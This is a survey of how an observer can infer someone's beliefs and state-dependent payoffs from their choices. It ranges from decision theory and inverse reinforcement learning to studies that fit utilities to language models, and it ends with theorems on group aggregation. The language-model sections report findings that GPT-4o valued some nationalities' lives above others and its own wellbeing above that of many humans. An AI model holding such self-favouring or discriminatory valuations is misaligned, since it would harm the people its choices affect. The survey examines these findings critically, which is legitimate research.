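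Their theory takes only acts and evidence as given and constructs the states from the evidence. It applies to an "experimentation tree", in which the agent makes her observations in a fixed order and the possible results of each one are mutually exclusive. For example, a chemist can weigh an unknown compound before or after analysing it. Either order gives a tree, but the two orders together do not. On a tree, a plan maximizes expected utility for some probability and some payoffs if and only if an agent following it never switches away from an act that she would choose after every possible next result.

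Borhani and Green prove the harder direction by constructing the payoffs. Suppose the plan selects b and rejects a at some stage. By the condition, at least one possible result of the next experiment leads to an act other than a, and the same is true after that result. So there is a path of results along which the plan never selects a again. Borhani and Green give this path its own state, in which a is worth 0 and every act selected from that stage onwards is worth 1. They use probabilities of 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, with larger ones for earlier stages. Each exceeds the sum of all later ones, so nothing that happens later can make up for what a loses in this state.

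These payoffs of 0 and 1 are unlikely to resemble anything the chemist cares about. The theorem shows that some expected-utility explanation exists, and Borhani and Green point out that even the probability in that explanation is not unique.

When the pieces of evidence can overlap, the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. Borhani and Green show that it is not necessary using an example with five equally likely states. Act a is worth 1 in states 1, 2 and 3, and act b is worth 1 in states 4 and 5. The agent will next learn that the state is in {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 5} or {3, 4, 5}. Whichever she learns, she will prefer b, because it is better in two of the three remaining states. But she is right to prefer a now, because it is better in three of the five states. Averaging over the three pieces of evidence counts states 4 and 5 three times, because all three include them.

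Leo's choices show that the condition is not sufficient. They come from another of Borhani and Green's examples, in which the plan also selects a third act, here the hike, both before any evidence and after learning that it will be windy. Leo may next learn "rain or wind" or "calm or wind". Because the plan selects different acts in these two cases, the condition does not restrict its initial choice. The contradiction appears only when the choices after both lessons are compared with the separate choices for calm and for rain.

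Applying the condition to every division of an event into mutually exclusive parts makes it necessary again, but still not sufficient. Leo would violate this version, because he chooses the museum on "rain or wind" and on calm but the hike overall. Green, in *Reconciling Some Conflicting Evidence on Decision Making under Uncertainty*, gives an example with four states. When the agent knows which state is true, she chooses an act reserved for that state. She chooses f if two or all four states are still possible and g if three are. The only mutually exclusive parts that lead to the same act are two pairs of states, and she also chooses f for all four states together, so she satisfies the condition everywhere.

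A linear program finds a contradiction in four choices. The agent chooses f over g on states 2 and 3 and on all four states, but g over f on states 1, 2 and 3 and on states 2, 3 and 4. In each pair of events, states 1 and 4 appear once and states 2 and 3 appear twice. Adding the first two inequalities therefore requires a combination of payoffs to favour f, while adding the other two requires the same combination to favour g, so no payoffs satisfy all four.

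No single tree contains both "1, 2 or 3" and "2, 3 or 4", so an observer who watches this agent follow one fixed order of questions will never detect the contradiction. Green uses this to explain why laboratory experiments regularly find violations of expected utility while studies of people's ordinary decisions often don't. Doctors take a patient's history and order tests in an established sequence, whereas an experimenter can make them decide based on "an elevated temperature" in one case and "a high fever" in another. The explanation is plausible for agents like the one in his example, but it doesn't cover weighted utility, whose violations can appear after a single observation, as with the two operas.

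### Predicting without knowing beliefs

Once he has weighted payoffs, the observer can also predict how Ruth will respond to evidence that is less definite than a reliable forecast. Suppose evidence E has probability L(s) in state s. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each state is proportional to p(s)L(s), so Ruth should prefer the act with the higher value of

Σ L(s)p(s)u(x, s) = Σ L(s)V(x, s).

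The prior probability appears only inside V. In *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (1999), Wakker and Zank obtain a theory of this kind for sums of money by dropping Savage's fourth axiom, which concerns bets with different prizes. They conclude that Bayesian updating depends more on the sure-thing principle than on prior probabilities.

For example, suppose a red sunset comes before 20 per cent of rainy Saturdays, 40 per cent of calm ones and 30 per cent of windy ones. With c set to 1, the hike leads by 0.4 − 0.2r − 0.3w after a red sunset. Since r + w is below 1, the lead is always above 0.1, and the observer can predict that Ruth will hike even though he knows little about r and w. After any other sunset the lead is 0.6 − 0.8r − 0.7w, which can be anything between −0.2 and 0.6, so he can't predict her choice.

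Further choices narrow the range. Suppose a forecaster who knows the weather uses a random device to send Ruth a certain message on 70 per cent of rainy Saturdays and 40 per cent of calm ones, but never on windy ones. If Ruth understands this and is indifferent between the museum and the hike after getting the message, then 0.7r = 0.4c, so r is four sevenths of c. By varying the percentages, the observer can measure the ratio between any two weighted advantages as precisely as he likes. Conjoint measurement needed a rich set of acts for this, but here two acts are enough because the observer can vary the messages instead.

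However, no set of messages lets the observer recover more than weighted payoffs, so the trade-off between probability and payoff and the separate zeros both remain. He still can't tell how likely she thinks rain is, how much she values the museum in the rain, or whether she hopes for rain.

An observer could adopt a convention like Savage's, that some prize is worth the same in every state. But Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the resulting "unique" probability depends on which prizes he treats as constant. Suppose a dollar will buy one euro if the government wins an election and two if it loses, and someone is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar if the government wins and one that pays a dollar if it loses. An observer who treats the dollar as constant will conclude that she gives the government an even chance of winning. But a euro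 is worth a dollar if the government wins and half a dollar if it loses, so she would pay twice as much for a bet that pays a euro if the government wins as for one that pays a euro if it loses. An observer who treats the euro as constant will therefore conclude that she gives the government two chances in three.

### Asking about supposed probabilities

Wakker and Zank note that most attempts to identify the probability use information other than observable choices. For example, in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) ask the agent to suppose that the states have specified hypothetical probabilities, and require her actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have under that supposition.

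Suppose Ruth imagines that rain is as likely as dry weather. Her answers would then show that the museum's weighted advantage in the rain is twice the hike's on a dry day, 4 against 2. Her actual rankings show that it is two thirds, 2 against 3. Since only the probabilities have changed, her actual odds of rain must be a third of even odds, which gives a probability of 0.25. She never has to compare a rainy Saturday with a dry one, but the observer has to trust her report of what she would prefer in an imagined situation and assume that her payoffs would be the same there.

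### People who can influence events

Other methods rely on actual choices. In 1961 Jacques Drèze proposed studying agents who can influence which event occurs, and he returned to the idea with the economist Aldo Rustichini in 2004. Karni's later theory used the same idea to find bets that left Nora equally well off with or without a heart attack, but the observer had to see her actions, whereas Drèze's observer sees only which bets the agent prefers and when she wants their terms settled.

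Consider again the student who gets 10 from passing an exam and 0 from failing. For simplicity, suppose that she now doesn't mind how much she studies and can give herself any chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.8. The observer offers her a payment that she will receive only if she fails and a fair coin lands heads. She can have the coin tossed before she studies or after the exam.

Suppose the payment would raise her payoff from failing to 20. If the toss comes first, she can neglect her studies after heads, for an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18, and study after tails, for an average of 8. Her expected payoff is then 13. If the toss comes after the exam, failing is worth 10 on average, the same as passing, so her expected payoff is only 10. She will therefore want the early toss, which reveals that she can influence the result.

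Now suppose the payment would raise her payoff from failing to 10. With an early toss, she expects 10 after heads and 8 after tails, or 9 on average. With a late toss, failing is worth 5 on average, so she studies and expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The timing makes no difference to her because passing and failing are equally good after heads, so she can study as hard as is best for tails, whatever the observer puts there. If the payment makes failing better or worse than passing, he can always find another bet to put on tails so that she wants the early toss.

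The observer can therefore find a match between two events from choices alone. A second match at a different level lets him work out her probabilities, as it did for Ruth and Nora.

This method assumes that the student cares about the timing only because she can adapt her effort. If she disliked suspense, she would want the early toss for every payment, and the observer would find no match. Like Karni's method, it requires an agent with enough influence over the events, so it cannot reveal what Ruth thinks of the weather.

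### How often people change their minds

The economist Jay Lu found a method that does work for the weather. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that an observer can identify both the agent's beliefs and her payoffs in each state without seeing what she learns. The observer needs only to know how often she makes each choice under two kinds of information, one strictly more informative than the other. An earlier version assumed that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and that signals change her beliefs but not her tastes, according to UC Irvine's talk announcement, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016).

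Ruth's case illustrates why this works. On some Saturdays she has no information, and on others she gets a report that is right three times out of four, whether or not it rains. Her prior probability of rain is 0.25. A report of rain triples her odds of rain, and a report of dry weather divides them by three. Since it rains on a quarter of Saturdays, 37.5 per cent of the reports are of rain. A rival description gives her a prior of 0.5 and adjusts her payoffs to fit all her choices.

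| Probability of rain | Ruth's beliefs | Rival description |
|---|---|---|
| Without a report | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| After a report of rain | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| After a report of dry weather | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Average after a report | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Both descriptions predict the same choice in each situation, so the tests described so far cannot separate them. But a Bayesian agent's probability after a report must, on average, equal her prior. Ruth's true beliefs meet this condition. The rival description could meet it only if she heard "rain" half the time, and the observer can see from how often she changes her plans that she doesn't. The same argument rules out every other prior, because multiplying the odds by a fixed factor changes probabilities nonlinearly, and this nonlinearity affects the average more when beliefs are more spread out.

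Lu proves that choices under one kind of information are enough if the observer already knows how reliable the report is. With Ruth's report, the observer can solve 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.375, which gives p = 0.25. Lu suggests applications such as finding biases in hiring, lending and medical advice, where a decision could reflect either a belief about someone or a taste.

In this example the method also depends on reports arriving as often as Ruth expects. Suppose it actually rains on 40 per cent of Saturdays, but she still believes the figure is 25 per cent. She will hear "rain" 45 per cent of the time, and the only description whose average posterior equals its prior gives her a prior probability of rain of 0.4. The observer would mistake the actual frequency of rain for Ruth's belief. This is a serious weakness for finding out whether she is wrong about the weather, but less serious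 for studying people with long experience of the same decision.

Another difficulty is that the agent may decide what to learn. Lipnowski and Ravid (2022), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, study an agent who can acquire any signal at a cost before choosing. They prove that knowing the costs alone puts no restriction on her choices, so an observer who wants testable implications must also restrict how much each act can be worth in each state. Yet they also find that choices from one menu often determine what she would choose from every smaller menu, so prediction is again easier than finding out what she believes and values.

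### Betting on something that doesn't matter

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, adds a second uncertain fact, the proxy, in which the agent has no stake once the original state is given. Bets can then reveal what she believes about the proxy given each state, and Tsakas shows that these conditional beliefs are enough to identify her beliefs about the states themselves.

Mr. Smith's case suggests how this could work. Suppose a laboratory has tested his wife's blood and sealed the result. Whether she lives or dies, he doesn't care what the test showed. The observer offers him bets on the result that pay only if she lives. In that case, money is worth the same to him whether the result is positive or negative, so his choices reveal how likely he thinks a positive result is if she lives, say 0.8. Bets that pay only if she dies reveal how likely he thinks a positive result is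 if she dies, say 0.3. He may value money quite differently in the two cases, but none of these bets requires him to trade money in one case for money in the other.

To work out her chances from these numbers, the observer needs something that connects the two cases. For example, Mr. Smith might accept a known overall rate of positive results. If that rate is 55 per cent, his probability p that she lives must satisfy 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.55, so p is 0.5.

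The added assumption is that Mr. Smith has no stake in the result, which an observer can often judge from the circumstances. The assumption would fail if he had chosen the treatment himself and a particular result would show that he had chosen badly. The proxy also has to be related to the operation. If he thought a positive result equally likely in both cases, it would reveal nothing about her chances.

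### When the agent sees fewer possibilities

All these methods assume that the agent distinguishes the same states as the observer. Minardi and Savochkin (2016), in *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, try to infer from the agent's choices which possibilities she distinguishes. In their model, acts still assign outcomes to the observer's states, as in Savage's theory, but the agent may group these states into coarser contingencies.

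They describe an investor who can buy shares in a firm that will pay a single dividend at the end of the year and then close. The observer distinguishes three states:

| State | Dividend | Half-year profit |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is strong and the firm expands | $4 | Low |
| Demand is strong and the firm doesn't expand | $2 | High |
| Demand is weak | $1 | Low |

At the start of the year, the investor will pay something for an option that is worth having only if the dividend is $4. But if she learns that the half-year profit is low, she will pay at most $1 for a share. No probability of expansion fits both choices, because a probability of zero would make the option worthless to her, and any positive probability would make a share worth more than $1 to her after a low profit. A linear program with these three states would therefore have no solution.

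In Minardi and Savochkin's explanation, she doesn't realize that profit can be low because the firm is expanding. Suppose she distinguishes only two contingencies, strong and weak demand, thinks them equally likely, and gives expansion a weight of 0.4 within strong demand. If she values money at face value, strong demand is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = $2.80 a share. When she learns an event, she keeps a contingency only if the states in it that are compatible with the event have enough weight, say at least half. Low profit is compatible with strong demand only if the firm expands. Since expansion's weight of 0.4 is below half, she drops strong demand when she learns that profit is low, and values the share at $1.

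If her coarse view explains her mistake after a low profit, it must also cause one after a high profit. A high profit means that the firm is not expanding and the dividend will be $2. But the states that remain possible carry 0.6 of the weight within strong demand, so she keeps that whole contingency and will pay up to $2.80. Minardi and Savochkin call the mistake after the low profit an exclusion error, because she dismisses a state that is still possible, and the one after the high profit an inclusion error, because she keeps a state that is no longer possible. The theory does not allow every violation of Bayes' rule, since this explanation would fail if she would pay only $2 after a high profit.

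To identify the investor's contingencies, the observer has to know how she ranks acts both at the start and after every event, and his own states have to include every distinction she makes. He also has to assume that news never improves her understanding, so a low profit, for example, doesn't prompt her to wonder whether the firm is expanding. Under these conditions, Minardi and Savochkin prove that her choices determine her contingencies uniquely. In the general version of the theory, she ranks acts by adding up one number for each contingency. Those numbers are again weighted payoffs, so the observer can learn which possibilities she considers but not how likely she thinks they are.

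## Inferring what artificial systems value

Researchers can study an artificial system more closely than an economist can study a person. They can put it in the same situation thousands of times, count how often it takes each action, and change its surroundings at will. This resolves some of the ambiguities in records of choices, but they still have to make assumptions about what the system believes.

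### Rewards that explain a robot's behavior

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn high rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the actions and infers rewards that would explain them. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in situation s. The reward r(s, a) is a number that measures how good that action is in that situation. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0.5, a reward counts half as much one step later and a quarter as much two steps later.

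Researchers in this field call the situations states. The agent knows which state it is in and can move to another, unlike in Savage's theory. The reward depends on the state and the action, so nobody has to specify an outcome.

If an agent always takes its best action, a reward that is the same everywhere explains anything it does, because every action is then equally good. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this difficulty, the main one, to the 1960s. The paper therefore studies an entropy-regularised agent, which maximises its discounted rewards plus k times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities over actions. This agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so the frequencies of its actions show how much better one is than another.

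Even so, many rewards fit. For any function v of situations, the reward

r(s, a) = k log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′)

explains the policy. Here T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over the possible next situations s′. The function v turns out to be the total value the agent expects from each situation, and every reward that explains the policy has this form.

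For example, suppose a robot moves between a hall and a kitchen. At each step it can stay or change rooms, and four times out of five it picks the action that leads to the kitchen, whichever room it is in. Let γ be 0.5, and let k be such that the robot is four times as likely to take one action as the other if the first action's total value is higher by 2. The table shows three of the infinitely many rewards that explain this behavior.

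| Situation and action | Paid for choosing the kitchen | Paid for being in the kitchen | Paid for entering, charged for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the hall, go to the kitchen | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| In the hall, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the kitchen, stay | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| In the kitchen, go to the hall | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Under the first reward, the robot is equally well off in both rooms. Under the second, it is better off in the kitchen, and under the third, it is better off in the hall, where it can still earn the reward for entering the kitchen. Its behavior therefore doesn't reveal which room it would rather be in, just as Ruth's choices don't reveal whether she hopes for rain. The function v corresponds to the separate zeros in Skiadas's additive theory. If γ is 0, the observer can add a different constant to the rewards in each situation, and if γ is above 0, he also has to correct for the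 situation that comes next.

Cao and colleagues point out that many popular methods tacitly assume v is the same everywhere, and so treat the agent as short-sighted. Those methods would return the first column even if the robot simply liked the kitchen.

### Observations that narrow the rewards down

The observer can tell the three rewards apart by watching the robot act with a different discount factor. If γ is 0, the robot considers only its next reward. It still heads for the kitchen four times out of five under the first reward, but half the time under the second and 16 times out of 17 under the third.

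Changing the environment can also help identify the reward. Suppose the door jams, so that half of the robot's attempts to change rooms fail. The odds that it chooses the kitchen remain 4 to 1 under the first reward, but fall to about 2.5 to 1 under the second and rise to about 6.3 to 1 under the third. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors or two environments are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, as long as the two cases differ in a way that no choice of v could hide.

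Assumptions can sometimes replace the second observation. If the reward depends only on which room the robot is in, only the second column remains. A deadline can also replace the second observation if the reward stays the same over time and the observer knows what each final position is worth, because the robot has less future to consider as the deadline approaches. For this, the robot must also be able to reach every situation and have sufficiently varied ways of spending its time.

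The observer also has to know how the agent turns rewards into actions. A robot that usually does what is best for it under one reward behaves exactly like a robot that usually does what is worst for it under the opposite reward. Both descriptions are about equally simple, so choosing the simpler one doesn't help. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2017) makes this claim in general. The observer therefore needs some independent reason to think that the robot is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

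More recent work has made estimation more precise without removing these ambiguities. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one of the rewards that fit the agent's behavior, and gives finite-sample guarantees for recovering it. More data brings the estimate closer to that reward, which may not be the agent's own.

Other researchers have applied the method to language models to reconstruct the rewards implicit in the models' training on human feedback. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that these attempts inherit the same ambiguity. It proposes treating failures as constraints on the reward rather than as noise, and offers a proof that this excludes some incorrect reward functions.

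### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent knows what its actions will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study the reverse case, in which the observer can see how much utility the agent gets but doesn't know its world model, the causal model it uses to predict the results of its actions. They assume this model makes correct predictions in the environment where the observer watched the agent, and ask what the agent will do in a new one.

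In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Forty per cent of patients have a certain level of blood pressure, and among them treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The data don't show how the treatments would work on the other 60 per cent if all patients took a second drug that fixed their blood pressure at this level. The AI could believe that, with the second drug, treatment 1 would work for anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. Treatment 1's success rate could therefore be up to 80 percentage points higher than treatment 0's or up to 40 points lower, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

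If 90 per cent of patients already had this blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 90 to 100 per cent for treatment 1 and 45 to 55 per cent for treatment 0. The AI would then certainly choose treatment 1. In general, the more often the old environment resembled the new one, the more the observer can predict. If the AI learns that something about certain variables has changed, but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

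In the case of the red sunset, an observer could predict Ruth's choice without knowing her beliefs because the sunset only changed the probabilities of three kinds of weather in which he had already watched her choose. This case is different because the new drug changes what the treatments do.

Bellot and colleagues also show that we cannot tell from an AI's behavior whether it intends to be unfair. They judge fairness by whether the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. No patient belongs to both groups, so any behavior is compatible with an intention to be fair. The AI's beliefs about the harm it causes are easier to infer because the data limit what those beliefs could be.

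The results assume that the observer can see the utility the AI pursues. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has its own idea of health instead of the recorded one. If at least 90 per cent of the patients recorded as healthy are also healthy in the AI's view, Treatment 1 could be behind by as much as 64 points instead of 40. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, he can't predict anything about the new environment. He therefore needs some knowledge of both the AI's beliefs and its values, but not full knowledge of either.

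### Utilities fitted to sentences

A researcher can also ask a language model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, called them observations about the world, and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

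They then fitted a utility to each outcome x, with a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

The larger models were more coherent on several measures. The largest formed cycles on less than 1 per cent of all sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a model that answered at random. Their fitted utilities also better predicted the choices not used in the fitting, and their utilities for lotteries were closer to the average utility of the prizes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

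This exercise resembles Jeffrey's theory more than Savage's, because the models compare pieces of news. The utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, as Jeffrey's averaging formula requires. Like Demski's argument, the exercise doesn't require a utility for complete worlds.

Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates. They report that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Whether this is right depends partly on how consistent the models' choices remain under changes that shouldn't matter.

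### Rewording, reordering and better options

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, changed the spelling, wording and labels, and inserted long passages of computer code. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But the researchers ran these checks only on GPT-4o and its smaller version, and a correlation over hundreds of outcomes can be high even when many outcomes with similar utilities switch order.

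The order of the options has a larger effect. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A whichever of the two was listed as A. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues reasonably conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders improves the fit of the utilities across many models.

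Averaging doesn't always solve the problem. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated what models would pay for particular features and found order bias in every model. In the smaller ones, the bias was so strong that the researchers could not fit a standard choice model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer. It requires two labels for the same option to receive the same probability, so label bias can be measured as a violation of that requirement.

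A single utility may be the wrong description even without such biases. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had models compare every pair of items in four sets, including jokes and the half-lives of isotopes, and controlled for order, wording and labels. Several rankings predicted the answers better than one. For example, a model that switches equally often between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time, although each ranking is consistent.

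Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model that likes an option also likes an improved version of it. They took 100 statements from the earlier study, wrote seven versions of each that varied in desirability, and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. The share of comparisons won should never fall from the least desirable version to the most. Shares of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 fail the test because they fall from 0.50 to 0.48.

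On average, only 59.5 per cent of these series passed, even though the models picked the better version in 97.3 per cent of direct comparisons between two versions. Four of the 16 configurations show that the test is harder to interpret than these figures suggest.

| Model | Series that never fall | Series with a significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
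| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.5, before any training as an assistant | 10.1% | 87.4% |

A model that rejects all seven versions every time passes the test, because a flat series never falls. Opus 4.6, which had also written the versions, had the highest score but the fewest significant trends, and its series were unusually flat. GLM-4.5 usually responded to improvements, but its series rarely rose without a dip. Some of the failures may therefore be small fluctuations in a generally sensible pattern. Ajayi and colleagues reply that the models answer decisively in individual comparisons, so close choices can't explain all the reversals.

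The results give good reason to doubt that larger models are always more coherent. The small version of GPT-5.4 did better than the full one, both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but GLM-4.5's score as an assistant fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. The models were also much less consistent about religion and personal freedom than about saving lives and species.

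### From answers to actions

Even if a model's answers are perfectly consistent, they might have no influence on what it does. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to compare the principles a model endorses in general with its decisions in concrete scenarios. But those decisions are still answers to questions about what to choose.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model ranked that outcome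 high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other models judged the work without seeing the promise.

| Difference between the prompts | How often the first won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranking outcome, low-ranking outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort, no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could have done better or worse work and that the judges would have noticed the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it elsewhere.

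This is strong evidence against using fitted utilities to predict effort, but weaker evidence that the models have no preferences. A model has a reason to work harder for an outcome only if it believes that the sponsor exists and that better work would make the outcome more likely. The experiment did not measure these beliefs. The effect of harmful causes shows that the models didn't ignore the promise, although they may have responded to training against harmful requests instead of weighing the outcome.

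### What a fixed description assumes

All utilities fitted to sentences depend on the model interpreting each sentence as the experimenter does. For example, it is unclear what receiving a kayak would mean for a language model, so the model might imagine a person receiving it or treat the question as one about what people generally prefer. The claim that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of many humans is open to the same doubt, because it assumes that the model interprets sentences about GPT-4o's wellbeing as being about itself.

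Asking about an "implied" state of the world also makes values harder to infer, because how desirable a piece of news is depends on beliefs as well as values. Two models with the same values can rank two sentences differently because they draw different conclusions from them. If a model believes that saving a life in one country usually means saving a child and in another an elderly patient, its exchange rate between lives in the two countries will partly reflect that belief.

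The checks with translations and different wordings show that a model interprets a sentence fairly consistently, not that it interprets it as the experimenter intended. One remedy is to let the model answer that the question is too vague. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allows the answers "equal" and "depends" in moral dilemmas, leaves them out of the rankings and reports how often they occur. But "depends" also raises the question of which events the preference depends on.

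### Costs for actions in different states

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, come closer to deriving a payoff for each act in each state. They gave models clinical cases and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate prompts, they asked for the probability that the patient was ill. They used both sets of answers to estimate the relative weight the models gave to avoiding missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals.

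Suppose a model can only diagnose the illness or rule it out, and diagnoses it once the probability passes 0.2. It must then treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. But if the model outputs 0.2 when it acts as if the probability were one third, the true ratio is only two. Yamin and colleagues tried other ways of asking for probabilities and found no significant change in the results. This is reassuring, though every method still relies on the probabilities the model outputs.

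The estimate also assumes, by convention, that a correct diagnosis has zero loss whether or not the patient is ill, and that deferring has the same loss in both cases. This gives the two states a common zero, as Savage's constant acts did, so we can't tell from the estimated losses whether the model would rather the patient were healthy.

The models made decisions that were fairly consistent with the estimated costs, but all of the models had trouble describing those costs or adopting others on request. The costs a model states are therefore a poor substitute for the ones that explain its decisions. When other agents are involved, the observer also needs to know what the model expects them to do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes that a model's actions in strategic settings depend on these beliefs as well as on its preferences.

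None of these studies elicits a model's ranking of act-event pairs. A researcher could ask, for example, whether deferring, supposing that the patient is ill, would be worse than a false alarm, supposing that the patient is healthy. Two matches between illness and health, together with the model's choices, would imply a probability of illness, which the researcher could compare with the one the model reports. The researcher would not have to specify what deferring leads to. But the model would have to treat "the patient is ill" as a supposition and not as new information about the case, and the findings of Zhou and Ackerman suggest that its answers might not agree with its decisions.

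## Combining several agents without shared outcomes

Suppose Ruth has to agree on a Saturday outing with her friend Sam, who has his own expectations about the weather and gets something different out of museums and hikes. They want a joint ranking of the acts, and perhaps also joint expectations about the weather to base it on. The best-known theorem about joint rankings covers an easier case, in which group members agree on the possible outcomes of each option and how likely each outcome is.

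### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The members of a group rank lotteries, which yield outcomes from a shared list with known chances. Each member ranks them by expected utility, and so does the group. The group also satisfies a Pareto condition: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant:

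U₀ = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

For example, suppose Ruth's utilities are 10 for a concert, 5 for a film and 0 for a dinner, while Sam's are 0, 5 and 10. Both are indifferent between the film and a fair coin toss between the concert and the dinner. By the Pareto condition, the group must be indifferent too, so its utility for the film is halfway between its utilities for the concert and the dinner. Every weighted sum of Ruth's and Sam's utilities has this property. A group that preferred the film to the coin toss because the film leaves nobody with 0 would violate the Pareto condition.

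The proof has two steps. First, if two lotteries give every member the same utility, the Pareto condition makes the group indifferent between them, so the group's utility depends only on the list of its members' utilities. Second, mixing two lotteries with a coin averages each member's utility and the group's, and only a weighted sum plus a constant always preserves averages, so the group's utility must have that form. Some weights could still be negative, but they can all be chosen to be zero or more if the group must also rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does.

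The conclusion still holds approximately if the group violates the Pareto condition slightly. Suppose the group sometimes prefers one option to another when no member does, but by at most ε on its own utility scale. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that some weighted sum of the members' utilities is then within ε/2 of the group's utility for every option.

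Harsanyi's lotteries require more agreement than most groups have. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that the members must agree on all the probabilities, although people who want the same things often disagree about how to get them. Shared outcomes are less essential. Nascimento states the theorem for any set of options that one can mix, and Ruth and Sam can toss a coin to choose between the museum and the hike without listing the possible outcomes of either. If both rank such tosses by expected utility, a joint ranking that respects their unanimous preferences adds up their overall values for the acts, but it does not give the group a shared belief about the chance of rain.

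### Members who disagree about the facts

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, study a group that needs beliefs of its own. They assume that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. The group must adopt any belief that all its members share, and it must never choose an option when every member prefers an available alternative. They prove that the group's beliefs must then always be those of one particular member.

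In 1995 the economist Philippe Mongin proved a similar result for Savage's theory without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives an easier proof for acts that assign lotteries to states. Choose a reference consequence and set its utility to 0 for everyone. An act that yields consequence c in state s and the reference consequence in all other states is worth pᵢ(s)uᵢ(c) to member i. By the same reasoning as in Harsanyi's theorem,

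p₀(s)u₀(c) = Σ aᵢpᵢ(s)uᵢ(c),

where the sum runs over the members and the subscript 0 stands for the group. An act that yields c in every state gives u₀(c) = Σ aᵢuᵢ(c). Substituting this for u₀(c) shows that

Σ aᵢ(p₀(s) − pᵢ(s))uᵢ(c) = 0

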